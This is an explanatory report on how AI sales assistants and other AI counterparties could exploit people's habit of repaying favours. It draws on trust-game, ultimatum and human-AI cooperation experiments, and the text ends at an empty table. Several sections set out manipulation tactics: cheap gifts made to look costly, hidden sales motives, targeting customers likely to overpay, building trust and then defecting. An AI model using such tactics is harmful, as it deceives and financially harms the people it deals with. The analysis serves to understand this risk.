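# AI counterparties that exploit human reciprocity in markets and negotiation

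## Reciprocity and the games that measure it

People tend to repay kindness, even when they don't have to and won't be rewarded for it. An AI counterparty, meaning an AI system on the other side of a deal from a person, can use that habit to make money for whoever runs it. Suppose a furniture shop's website has a sales assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to converse and follow instructions. A customer mentions an awkward corner in her living room. The assistant draws her a free floor plan in a few seconds, then asks whether she would like to add a $120 fabric protection plan for her sofa. She doesn't need the protection plan, but she buys it because refusing after so much help feels rude.

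There is little direct evidence that AI sellers profit by exploiting human reciprocity. Reciprocity between people is well documented, and economists have gathered much of the evidence with a few simple games played for real money.

### The rule and the motives behind it

The customer's discomfort comes from a social rule called the reciprocity norm. In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner wrote that people should help, and should not injure, those who have helped them. He hypothesised that this rule is part of every moral code. The encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of* lists only the very young, the sick and the old as exempt. The return has to match the benefit only roughly. This does no harm between neighbours, who don't want to keep exact accounts, but it also helps a seller, because the customer has no standard for judging how large a purchase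 a free floor plan deserves.

The norm also has a hostile side, under which people may answer harm with harm. The two sides may not be equally strong. Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* describes work by University of Chicago researchers, who found that people retaliate against selfishness more than they reward generosity, even when they only imagine the slight.

People may return a favour for either of two reasons, and the difference matters to anyone hoping to exploit them. In *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, Sobel (2005) describes intrinsic reciprocity as giving up something of one's own to repay kind treatment when no future gain depends on it. Strategic reciprocity, which Sobel calls instrumental, is repaying to keep a profitable relationship going or to earn a good name. A wholesaler who ships good stock to a regular client may be thinking only of the next order,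 whereas a tourist who tips in a restaurant she will never visit again has no such reason.

In daily life, intrinsic reciprocity is hard to tell apart from strategic generosity, because most dealings could lead to further ones. When people expect to meet again, strategy seems to account for much of their generosity. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014), pairs played a game with no fixed end in which a player could accept a loss for the other's benefit. The sacrifices mostly fitted selfish calculation about later rounds, although past kindness also had a subtler influence. To see intrinsic reciprocity clearly, an experimenter has to rule out future dealings between the players.

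### The trust game

The trust game measures reciprocity. An investor starts with $10 and decides how much of it to send to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. If the investor sends all $10, the trustee receives $30 and decides how much to send back. The players do not learn each other's identity and do not play again, so a purely selfish trustee returns nothing. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, and the $10 is never tripled. If the trustee instead sends back $15, both are better off than if the investor had sent nothing, because the investor has $15 instead of $10 and the trustee has $15 instead of nothing.

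The fraction of the tripled money that comes back is the return share. An investor breaks even when it is one third.

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the game to rule out the usual selfish reasons for cooperating: reputation from repeated play, binding contracts and the threat of punishment. They gave the trustee $10 as well, and made sure that not even the experimenters could link a decision to a person. According to EconPort's online handbook entry on the experiment, also titled *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 investors sent something, and the average was $5.16. They got back about 50 cents less than they had sent, a return share of roughly 30%.

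That average combines trustees who behaved very differently. Of the 28 whose investors had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the investor had sent. These investors were therefore about as likely to profit as to lose nearly everything they sent.

Berg and colleagues then ran the game with new players, who first saw a summary of what the earlier ones had done. Investors sent about the same amount, $5.36 on average, but trustees now returned $6.46, so investors gained $1.10 on average, whereas the earlier ones had lost slightly. The improvement in returns was significant only at the 10% level and came from a few dozen students, but it suggests that people repay more readily when they can see that others in their position have repaid.

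*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent 50% of their money and trustees returned 37% of what they could, figures also quoted in *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, an investor who sends $10 and sees it tripled gets back $11.10, a profit of $1.10. Some experimenters only double the money, so the same share brings back $7.40. This helps to explain why investors lost money on average in the original experiment and in many of the replications, as *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports.

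The averages also vary with the details of the set-up. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper by Johnson and Mislin on 84 experiments, found that the average share investors sent ranged from 31% to 76% across studies. Differences in procedure accounted for about 40% of the variation in sending and 30% of the variation in returns. One such difference is whether trustees start with money of their own. In the versions described in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, trustees started with none and returned 60% and 47% of the sum invested, compared with about 90% in the original.

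Kovacs and colleagues ran the game outside the university, with 7,236 participants from samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. Investors sent 60% of their money, and trustees returned 34% of what they held. Trustees were more generous than this suggests when compared with the older figure, because the 34% is a share of everything they could return, including their own 10 units. If an investor sends 5 units, the trustee receives 15 and holds 25. Returning 34% of that gives the investor 8.5 units, well above the 5 sent.

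Some of the money that trustees send back is generosity rather than repayment. People also give to strangers in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to hand to another who has no say. The economist James Cox separated the two motives in a test that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) describe in *Trust Games and Beyond*. In one version, trustees played the normal game and sent back $4.94 on average. In the other, they held comparable sums, but the other player had made no choice and so had shown no trust. These trustees sent $2.06 on average. About 40% of the apparent repayment would therefore have come without any kindness to repay, and the remaining $2.88 is a fairer measure of reciprocity. Kovacs and colleagues similarly found that how much a person gave in the dictator game predicted her returns as a trustee better than any other trait they measured. They also found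 that reciprocity mattered most when the trustee had received only a small amount, which suggests that small favours are not necessarily harmless.

### Gift exchange and ultimatums

The gift-exchange game comes closer to an ordinary purchase or job. One player offers a wage or a price and asks for a certain level of effort or quality in return. The other player then chooses how much to deliver, and receives the payment whatever she chooses. Delivering more costs her money, and nobody can enforce the request. A selfish worker therefore takes the wage and does the minimum, and an employer who expects this pays the minimum. In the experiments that Levitt and List (2007) summarise in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, employers typically offer more than they must, and workers respond to higher offers with more effort, as if returning a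 gift.

The ultimatum game shows the hostile side of the reciprocity norm. A proposer suggests how to split a sum, such as $10, and a responder accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept a single dollar. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, reports that in North America and Western Europe offers usually average 30% to 40% of the sum, the most common offer is an even split, and responders reject about half of the offers at or below 30%. Fairness norms vary, and among the Machiguenga of Peru the most common offer was 15%. Rejections are more revealing than generous offers, because a generous proposer may only be afraid of a refusal, while a responder who turns down $2 has paid $2 to punish someone she will never meet. Responders are less willing to punish when it costs them more. Levitt and List report an experiment with stakes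 of up to eight days' wages in which responders accepted a given percentage more often when the total was larger.

### Outside the laboratory

These games are played in an unusual setting, where a researcher gives people money and observes how they treat each other. Guala, a philosopher of economics, argues that one well-known result, costly punishment, is an artefact of such settings. He accepts that people in laboratories pay to punish those who take without giving, but denies that this sustains cooperation elsewhere. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, people rely on criticism, gossip and ostracism, which demand little of those who use them. Villages in the Italian Alps that shared pastures hired guards and let them keep a third of each fine, so the guards earned money by punishing offenders.

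Guala does not extend the charge to repaid kindness. He says that its prospects "look brighter at first sight", and cites surveys, laboratory work and natural field experiments, in which people go about their normal business unaware that they are being studied. But he gives the matter only a few lines, and his list of citations is not a strong defence.

Levitt and List's criticism goes further because it also covers kindness. They argue that people act more generously when someone is watching, which is always the case in a laboratory. In one dictator-game study, 46% of players gave away at least $3 of $10, compared with 16% when the experimenters could not tell who had given what.

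In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, List (2006) brought experienced sports-card dealers into the laboratory, where, like everyone else, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more. He then sent buyers to the dealers' own tables at a card show to offer various prices without mentioning the experiment. There, dealers rewarded higher offers with better cards only when their reputation was at stake. When the buyer seemed unable to have the card graded, or unlikely to return, paying more bought hardly any extra quality.

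Being watched is probably not the whole reason people return money in the trust game. Berg and colleagues concealed each player's choices from the experimenters and still saw money come back, and *Trust games* found that such concealment made no significant difference across studies. Students' eagerness to oblige doesn't explain it either, because students returned less than other people did. The card show is strong evidence about dealers, who sell for a living and have had years to unlearn any habit that costs them money. It doesn't show whether customers repay sellers, because the customers were List's own agents following a script. The result is more worrying than reassuring for this report's subject, because buyers who paid extra in good faith would have met professionals who kept the difference.

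Players may also never quite believe that a meeting is one-off. They may apply rules that serve them well among people they will see again to situations where those rules do not fit. Guala finds this explanation inconclusive, since people behave differently when they know that a game will be repeated. Economists have struggled to agree on why people reciprocate, as Malmendier et al. (2014) note in *Rethinking Reciprocity*. A seller can profit from reciprocity without knowing its cause, and gains just as much if customers repay strangers by mistake, out of a habit formed among friends.

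### When repayment becomes exploitation

Levitt and List note in a footnote that, outside the laboratory, sophisticated parties may design the terms of a deal to profit from other people's quirks. In a trust game, the players are amateurs who are assigned their roles at random, and neither wrote the rules. This difference between the laboratory and the market matters more here than the others.

Profiting from reciprocity is not wrong in itself. When a grocer hands out a slice of cheese, the shopper feels a slight pull to buy and goes home with cheese she enjoys. Both sides gain, as they do when a trustee returns $15 out of $30. Exploiting reciprocity means inducing someone to give a return that leaves her worse off than no exchange would, and that she would not give if she knew the giver's real costs, aims or identity. A regular who overpays at a struggling café, knowing what the coffee costs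 and where the money goes, ends up poorer but is not exploited, because only the first condition holds.

The furniture customer, by contrast, paid $120 for $30 of benefit if the floor plan was worth $10 to her and the protection plan $20. Both conditions hold if she would also have refused to pay had she known that the floor plan cost the shop less than a cent and that the assistant offers one to every visitor to sell protection plans.

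When an AI gives first and a person over-repays, the AI has the investor's role in the trust game. The game is an imperfect guide to this exchange because the trustee still gains. A trustee who receives $30 and returns 37% of it keeps $18.90, which leaves her better off than if the investor had sent nothing. The standard game shows that people repay, but it isn't designed to show harm, which requires a gift worth less to the receiver than what she gives in return.

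An AI can also exploit a person who trusts first, by acting as the trustee and keeping the money. The game measures this harm directly, since an investor who sends $10 and gets nothing back loses $10. In the original experiment, where the trustees were human, nearly half of those who had received a worthwhile sum returned little or nothing. Investors send money because they expect kindness to be met with kindness, which is the other half of Sobel's definition of reciprocity.

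People's wariness of betrayal gives them some protection against this. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment in which players could keep a safe 10 units or take a gamble that paid 15 or 8. Players demanded better odds when the bad outcome meant that another person had betrayed them than when a lottery produced it. A counterparty that wants people's money therefore has to overcome some suspicion, which it can do by being kind. It may repay a few small sums in full or keep up a friendly conversation for weeks. A person who then makes a large payment is returning a favour as well as taking a risk.

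## Why returning unrewarded trust can be exploited

People who return kindness have to judge how kind the other side was, which they can't observe directly. A buyer who gets a free floor plan or a friendly message from a seller must guess what it is worth, what else the seller could have done, and what the seller hoped to gain. An AI counterparty can profit by influencing those guesses, often for less than real kindness would cost.

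### A formula for repaying kindness

The economist Matthew Rabin published the first formal model of this behaviour in 1993. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, adapted it to situations in which one side acts first and the other responds. In their model, a person tries to make this sum as large as possible:

own payoff + Y × (her kindness to the other) × (the other's kindness to her, as she perceives it)

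Y measures how much she cares about reciprocity. If Y is zero, she is selfish. Either kindness term can be negative, and two negatives multiply to a positive, so she gains from returning harm as well as kindness.

A player's kindness is the payoff she believes she is giving the other player, minus the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given. Purely wasteful choices don't count when calculating the least, since otherwise anyone would count as kind for not ruining both sides. The recipient calculates perceived kindness the same way, using guesses about the giver's beliefs.

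Suppose that when a shop helps a customer, the shop loses 1 point and she gains 2. She can then buy an extra she doesn't need, which loses her 1 point and gains the shop 2. If the shop helps and she buys, each ends up with 1 point. If it helps and she leaves, she has 2 points and the shop has lost 1. If the shop doesn't help and she doesn't buy, both have 0. *Modelling Kindness* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2018) uses the same payoffs for a firm that sets a wage and a worker who chooses how hard to work.

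If she thinks the shop expected nothing in return, she believes it meant her to have 2 points when it could have left her with none. The midpoint is 1, so the perceived kindness is 2 − 1 = 1. If she thinks the shop was counting on the sale, she believes it meant her to have only 1 point. The midpoint is then 0.5, so the perceived kindness is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same help therefore looks twice as kind when the shop seems to expect nothing back.

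This can determine whether she buys. Her kindness to the shop is 1 if she buys and −1 if she leaves. With a Y of 0.75, the sums are as follows.

| What the customer believes | Perceived kindness | Value of buying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The help is worth 2 points, and the shop expected nothing | 1 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| The help is worth 2 points, and the shop expected a sale | 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.63 |
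| The help is worth 0.5 points, and the shop expected a sale | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

She buys only in the first case. If the shop persuades her that she is in the first case when she is actually in the third, it exploits her reciprocity, because she ends up half a point worse off than if she had never walked in and would have refused to buy had she known.

The formula does not include what a gift costs the giver, so a $10 discount and a floor plan that costs a fraction of a cent to produce count equally if the customer values them equally. The exception is a gift that could not leave the giver worse off, whatever the other person did. The formula leaves out wasteful choices, and withholding such a gift would be wasteful, so the giver gets no credit for it. A seller therefore does best with help that costs almost nothing but looks as if it costs something.

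In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's equilibrium, people's beliefs about each other are correct, so exploitation happens outside it, among people who have not yet learned what the seller is doing. The model seems to describe behaviour reasonably well. *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* tested it in two games and found that second movers behaved broadly as it predicts. About 80% of first movers acted consistently with either the model or plain self-interest, and nearly all the rest were kinder than the model allows.

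### Choosing whom to be kind to

A seller gains nothing from being kind to people who don't repay it. The trust game shows how much a seller could gain by knowing who they are. In the version where the money sent is tripled, an investor gains 3r − 1 dollars for every dollar sent, where r is the share of the tripled money that the recipient returns. At the average return of 37%, the investor gains 11 cents per dollar.

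In a hypothetical population, half the people return 55% and the other half 19%, so the average is still 37%. An investor who sends $10 to each of 100 people gains $110 on $1,000. If she sends $10 only to each of the 50 more generous people, she gains 65 cents per dollar, or $325 on $500. She earns about three times as much from half the money because she no longer loses 43 cents on every dollar sent to the others.

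The investor could profit from software that predicts imperfectly who will repay. If three quarters of the 50 people it picked were generous, she would gain $190. She would do better than if she sent money to everyone as long as slightly more than 60% of those picked were generous. She could also make money in a population whose average return is below one third, where sending money to everyone would lose money.

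The amount people return varies widely rather than falling into two groups, and Kovacs and colleagues found that how much a person gives in the dictator game helps predict how much they return. Trustees still gain when an investor uses these predictions to target them. The predictions would be more dangerous if used by a seller whose gifts are worth little, because they would identify the customers most likely to overpay.

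### Intentions and motives

The model assumes that people respond to what the giver meant, and *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) found that they largely do. The researchers paired students in Zurich and gave each student 12 points. The first player could give away up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 from the second player. The second player could then send points back as a reward or spend points to punish the first. In one version, the first player chose how much to give or take. In the other, an experimenter decided this by rolling dice in front of the second player, with odds that matched the choices of earlier players.

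After the largest possible gift, second players sent back an average of 6.55 points if a person had chosen the amount, but only 1.39 if a dice roll had set it. They also punished the largest theft by 8.09 points when a person was responsible, compared with 1.43 when it was set by dice. With dice, 30% of second players behaved entirely selfishly, whereas nobody did when a person chose. Because second players still repaid some of what they received through dice rolls, Falk and colleagues call models based purely on intentions, including Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's, incomplete.

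When customers repay a sales assistant's favours, they do so mostly because they believe it chose to help them. They will give little in return if they see its help as more like a roll of the dice than a person's choice.

People also judge an offer by the options the giver turned down. Falk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which proposers could offer to keep 8 points and give 2. Responders rejected this offer 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5 points each, but only 9% of the time when the alternative was to keep all 10. A seller can make an ordinary offer look kind by letting the customer believe that the alternative was worse. The seller can also avoid blame by denying that it had a choice. Falk and colleagues observe that this is why politicians and business leaders so often say "there is no alternative". An AI sales assistant could present a discount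 as its own idea and a fee as company policy.

It is less clear whether people discount a gift when the giver hopes to profit from it. Under Rabin's definition of kindness, a firm that pays well because it is confident of getting harder work in return isn't kind, because paying less would have left both sides worse off. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger disagree. They argue that friends who expect to benefit from a friendship can still be kind, though they admit they are relying on introspection.

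Experimental results are mixed. In *Testing Theories of Reciprocity*, Stanca, Bruni and Corazzini (2007) had 96 students in Milan play a game in which one player could send tokens to another, who could send some back in a second stage. In one version, everyone knew about the second stage from the start. In the other, it came as a surprise, so the first player could not have been hoping for a return. The correlation between gifts and returns was 0.52 when the second stage was a surprise and 0.35 when it was expected. Six of the 24 responders ignored the size of the gift when the giver might have been hoping for a return, compared with one of 24 when that was impossible.

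This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the results were only marginally significant and the median planned return was 4 tokens in both versions. Suspicion weakened the link between gift and return but did not clearly reduce how much people sent back. *Perceived motives and reciprocity* (Orhun, 2018) provides firmer support. In its two experiments, people repaid the same helpful act less when the giver was more likely to have had a strategic motive.

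Strassmair (2009), in *Can intentions spoil the kindness of a gift?*, didn't find that trustees return less when investors have more reason to hope for a reward. In her trust game, a lottery gave trustees either an 80% or a 50% chance of being able to return anything, and those who could returned similar amounts in both cases. The contrast was mild, since investors could hope for a reward either way, and only about 30 trustees got to make a decision. Woods and Servátka (2016), in *Nice to You, Nicer to Me*, similarly studied generosity that benefits the giver more than the receiver. Participants rated it as less generous but didn't repay it less.

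Sellers may therefore gain by hiding a commercial motive, but a customer who recognizes it may still pay. For example, a diner can suspect that a waiter is being charming for the tip and still tip him well.

### Overlooking the other side's temptation

People who trust first make a different mistake. They think about what they could win or lose, but too little about what the other side would gain by betraying them. Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, observed this by hiding the payoffs of a trust game behind boxes. Before each of 24 decisions, 33 students could open any of the boxes. On average, they left at least one of the two boxes showing the trustee's temptation unopened 31% of the time. Although there were three boxes showing their own payoffs, they left at least one of those unopened only 15% of the time.

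A second experiment, run online, measured what people expected trustees to do. Evans and Krueger defined temptation as the share of the trustee's best possible payoff that he would give up by repaying. On their estimates, raising temptation from 20% to 60% cut the chance of repayment by about 35 percentage points, but people expected a fall of only about 21 points. People also gave their own expectations too little weight when deciding whether to trust.

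On average, these people underestimated how many trustees would repay, expecting 46% when 51% did. But they trusted too much when a trustee was unlikely to repay and too little when repayment was likely.

People neglect the odds of repayment less when something brings those odds to mind. *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2017) reports that each extra percentage point in the expected chance of repayment raised the odds of trusting by 0.8% when people stated their expectations only after playing, about 6% when they stated them just before each decision, and more than 13% when the researchers told them the chance. People trusted about as often in each version, so the reminder made them choose more carefully without making them more suspicious.

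An online customer is in a worse position than any of these players. Her screen has no box showing the commission on a protection plan, so she would have to think to ask about it and then believe the answer.

### Building a reputation and cashing it in

A counterparty that plans to keep the money eventually may have good reason to repay it for a while. In game theory, however, it has no such reason if both players are known to be selfish and they play the trust game for ten rounds. The trustee will keep everything in round ten, so the investor will send nothing then. The trustee therefore has no reason to repay in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the investor never sends anything.

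David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about whether a partner is selfish can lead selfish players to cooperate. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, explain that if some people repay kindness for its own sake, a selfish player may cooperate for most of the game to keep such a partner cooperating, and may also want to pass for such a person herself. A companion paper to the 1982 work, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), found that slight uncertainty about the players' payoffs makes building a reputation worthwhile even in games with a known end.

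In the repeated trust game, even a very small chance that the trustee is honest can be enough for an investor to trust him. Suppose honest trustees always return $15 of the $30, and selfish ones repay only when it serves them. In the last round, an investor who sends $10 gains $5 from an honest trustee and loses $10 to a selfish one, so she needs to believe the chance that he is honest is at least two-thirds. A round earlier she can be less sure, because even a selfish trustee has some reason to repay, so that she will trust him again. With two rounds left she needs a 44% chance that he is honest, with three rounds left 30%, and with ten rounds left less than 2%.

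An investor who starts just above 30% will receive her $15 in each of the first seven rounds. She learns nothing about the trustee from these repayments, because a selfish one would make them too. She is at risk only in the last three rounds, when a selfish trustee may stop repaying at any point.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applies similar reasoning to someone who gives advice or provides useful services and whose motives are uncertain. Such a person becomes credible by being reliable, and at some point may gain more by exploiting that credibility than by preserving it. A large stake can bring that point forward. Suppose an investor who has been sending $10 a round is persuaded to send $200, with nine ordinary rounds still to come. The trustee can keep all of the resulting $600 now, or he can return half and earn at most $150 from the remaining rounds, for a total of at most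 $450.

People often behave this way towards each other. Reuben and Suetens ran a repeated game in which players chose what to do if the current round was the last and what to do if it was not. The most common reason for cooperating was strategic, and players with that motive stopped cooperating in the last round. Outside the laboratory, the counterparty often has a further advantage, because a scammer knows which round is the last and the victim does not. Researchers have also trained an algorithm to win people's trust in this game and then stop repaying it.

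### What software changes

Salespeople and swindlers did all of this long before computers. AI could make it more profitable in several ways, but the experiments above didn't test any of them, because their players were human. Each is therefore an assumption in these calculations.

**Cheap attention (assumed).** If an hour of a salesperson's help costs a shop $20, the shop needs a good share of customers to repay it. If software gives the same help for a cent, almost any repayment is profit. The shop can then help everyone, with little need to predict who will repay. Prediction is still valuable when the gift costs real money, such as a discount or the small sums a scammer pays out to win trust.

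**Memory (assumed).** A shop assistant forgets most customers, but software that keeps a record of every conversation could learn how each customer responds to favours. That would improve predictions like those in the targeting example. In that invented population, getting every pick right instead of three in four raises the gain from $190 to $325.

**Testing at scale (assumed).** A firm can find wording that exploits reciprocity by trying different versions and keeping whichever sells most. To reliably detect a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of customers who buy, it would need to try each of two versions on about 15,000 people. A salesperson who serves 20 customers a day would need around six years to do that, whereas a busy website could finish in days. The people running the test might never notice that the winning version works by making customers feel indebted.

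**No guilt (assumed).** In the model, software can have a Y of zero, which means a customer's kindness doesn't affect what it does. Many human trustees return money when they could safely keep it, and a salesperson may be reluctant to mislead someone who has been friendly for weeks. This assumption is the least secure of the four. A language model trained to be honest may refuse to mislead a customer whether or not it feels anything, so whether the assumption holds depends on how a particular system behaves when its instructions reward exploitation.

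### Whether the market disciplines sellers

Economists typically reply to worries of this kind that a seller who cheats loses future business. In the classic version, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that sellers can keep their promises without a court to enforce them if the profit on future sales exceeds the gain from cheating now.

The reply is strong. A shop that makes $100 by selling a customer an unnecessary plan ends up $100 worse off if she leaves and would otherwise have brought it $200 in later profit. Software may make the threat of losing customers stronger, because the same assistant talks to everyone. One published transcript of a manipulative sales pitch could drive away thousands of a firm's customers, whereas a pushy salesperson would have driven away a few.

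But the customer will leave only if she notices the problem. If there is only a 40% chance that she notices and leaves, the expected loss is $80, and selling her the plan is profitable after all. Exploitation of reciprocity is particularly hard to notice. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) point out that a firm's brand suffers when advertising raises expectations that the customer's experience does not meet. The furniture customer's expectations may well be met. She received a useful floor plan and pleasant service, and the protection plan covers what the assistant said it would, so she may recommend the shop to her friends.

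Reputation also protects buyers only if the seller cares about future sales. List's sports-card dealers rewarded generous buyers only when their reputation was at stake, and many purchases resemble those in which it wasn't. People rarely buy sofas, for example, and a scammer can change names after every victim. Reputation should work best for a grocer whose regular customers can judge the goods themselves, and worst for a one-off purchase when the buyer never learns what it was worth.

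Competition also disciplines sellers, since a rival could offer plain service without unwanted extras. This helps customers who compare the full cost of what they end up buying, but those who compare only advertised prices may choose the shop that sells the extras. A shop that expects to earn $100 from protection plans can sell its sofas for less, and an honest rival then has to match the price out of its own profits, lose the sale or start selling protection plans too.

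## Whether people return favours to machines

An AI seller can exploit reciprocity only if customers feel inclined to repay software. Experiments with computers, robots and AI players suggest that people do repay machines, but usually less than they repay each other. Falk and colleagues found that people repay little when dice decide a gift, and customers may see a program's help in the same way.

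### Favours for a helpful computer

*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes an early test at Stanford University in which 76 people did two tasks. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the person needed and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, the computer asked for help in matching its colours to human perception, and people could do as many colour comparisons as they liked. Half did the second task on the same computer, and half moved to an identical one.

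After getting useful help from a computer, people who stayed at it did 11.0 comparisons on average, compared with 5.9 among those who moved to another computer. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60), got more answers right and reported feeling happier. Both groups had received the same help, so a general good mood doesn't explain the difference. After mediocre help, people who stayed made more mistakes than people who moved, which Fogg and Nass took as a sign of retaliation.

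The experiment was small, with 19 people in each of its four groups, and its printed statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports a t value of 6.83 for the number of correct answers, with a p value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) of less than 0.01. With groups of this size, a t of 6.83 would make p less than one in a million. The figures would fit much better if they were F values, which equal t squared. In that case the favour still had an effect, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a t of 6.83 would imply.

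Fifteen years later, a team at the University of Utah tried to repeat the result and failed (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012, *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*). The team asked students to rank items salvaged from a plane crash in the desert. A helpful computer appeared to search a large database for 22 seconds and returned relevant facts, while an unhelpful one stopped after two seconds and returned trivia. Students then ranked colours for the computer for as long as they wished. Those with the helpful computer did not do significantly more of this work.

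Gerritsen and colleagues' result is weak evidence against Fogg and Nass's original finding. They compared a helpful computer with an unhelpful one but had no group that switched machines, so they didn't repeat Fogg and Nass's main comparison. They also dropped seven people who had done an unusually large number of favours, which left 54. The remaining students varied so much that the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about nine favours, against an average of eleven. Gerritsen and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that students who grew up with computers no longer respond to them as people did in 1997.

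In a more recent experiment that came closer to a sale, Moberg, Downs and colleagues had Pepper, a humanoid robot, ask 72 people to buy raffle tickets (*Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, 2024). People were more likely to oblige if the robot had first done them a favour. A robot in the same room is harder to ignore than a chat window, so the result may not carry over to an online shop.

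### Taking advantage of cooperative AI

The evidence that people repay machines less comes mainly from games in which repayment costs money. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) report nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through an online labour market. They told each participant truthfully whether the other player was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

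In one of the games, a trust game, the first player could end the game at once, leaving both players with 60 cents, or trust the second player. The second player could then either give both of them $1.40 or take $2 and leave the first with nothing. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when a person had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had.

Participants took advantage of the AI even though they had not expected it to behave any worse than a person. Before learning what the first player had done, 79% of those paired with a person and 83% of those paired with an AI expected cooperation.

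At these rates, a person who trusts a stranger earns $1.05 on average, well above the safe 60 cents, while an AI that does so earns only 48 cents. An AI counterparty that gives away something of value therefore can't count on the returns that people get from each other. Still, a third of people gave up 60 cents for the sake of a program. Some of that may be generosity or a preference for equal splits rather than reciprocity. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no version in which the AI had shown no trust.

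People also cooperated less with AI than with other people in two games where both players chose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. The cooperation rate was 49% with people and 36% with AI. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, the rates were 69% and 56%.

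A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain these results. In the Stag Hunt game, a player who defected against a cooperative partner would finish ahead of the partner but earn less than by cooperating. People cooperated about as often with AI (80%) as with humans (86%) in this game. They took advantage of the AI when they could gain by it, and otherwise usually cooperated.

Karpus and colleagues then designed a game to test whether people repay kindness that brings the giver no benefit. Partway through, the partner could take a safe payoff or hand the decision back to the participant, who stood to gain from this although the partner did not. The participant could then split $2 equally or keep it all. When the partner was a person, 43% of participants who received this kindness shared the money, compared with 22% when the partner was an AI. Only about 50 people faced each kind of partner at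 that stage. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty when the partner was an AI.

The researchers suggest that people see another person's cooperation as a sacrifice, made after weighing self-interest against a shared interest, but see a machine's cooperation as something it was built to do. The dice results are consistent with this explanation.

The habit may also be partly cultural. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared these players with 604 of the earlier American participants. People in Japan cooperated with AI as much as with humans, and felt much the same about exploiting either.

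In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) at Jaume I University in Spain had people play prisoner's dilemmas against other people or against an artificial agent acting for a human. In single games, people cooperated as often with the agent as with other people. When the game was repeated a fixed number of times, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

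*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes a larger study, led by Fabian Dvorak of the University of Konstanz, with more than 3,000 participants and five games. One player either could or had to let ChatGPT decide, and the result determined how much real money both people received. When people knew that ChatGPT had made the decision, they trusted less, offered less and cooperated less. Unlike the Americans in Karpus and colleagues' experiments, they expected the program to be selfish, so their behaviour looks more like self-defence than exploitation. In fact, ChatGPT usually chose cooperatively. When participants couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was involved, they treated their partner as they would any other person.

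### Bargaining with AI in Osaka

None of these games involved haggling. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied bargaining over several stages with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. Each played ten rounds, changing partners and drawing a random role each time. In two of the three groups, the partner was OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4.

In each round, two players bargained over how to divide 100 points. Player 1 made an offer, which Player 2 could accept or reject. After a rejection, Player 2 made a counteroffer. If Player 1 rejected the counteroffer, she made a final offer. If Player 2 rejected that, both got nothing.

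Each rejection cut the value of Player 1's points by 40% and Player 2's by 60%. An even split was worth 50 points to each player at the first stage, 30 to Player 1 and 20 to Player 2 at the second, and 18 and 8 at the third.

If both players cared only about money, Player 1 would open by offering just 16 points, as working backwards shows:

- **Third stage:** Player 2 would accept almost nothing rather than get zero. Player 1 could keep nearly all 100 points, worth 36 to her after two delays.
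- **Second stage:** Player 2 would have to offer her 60 points, which are also worth 36 after one delay. He would keep 40, worth 16 to him.
- **First stage:** Player 1 would therefore need to offer him only 16.

One group bargained with people. A second bargained with the AI and knew that its points would not affect anybody's pay. In the third, the AI had a human beneficiary, meaning a person or firm that receives what an AI counterparty earns. A participant's pay in this group depended half the time on his own points and otherwise on the points of an AI that had bargained with somebody else. Conceding a point to the AI could therefore increase another participant's pay.

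| | Human partner | AI partner | AI partner with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
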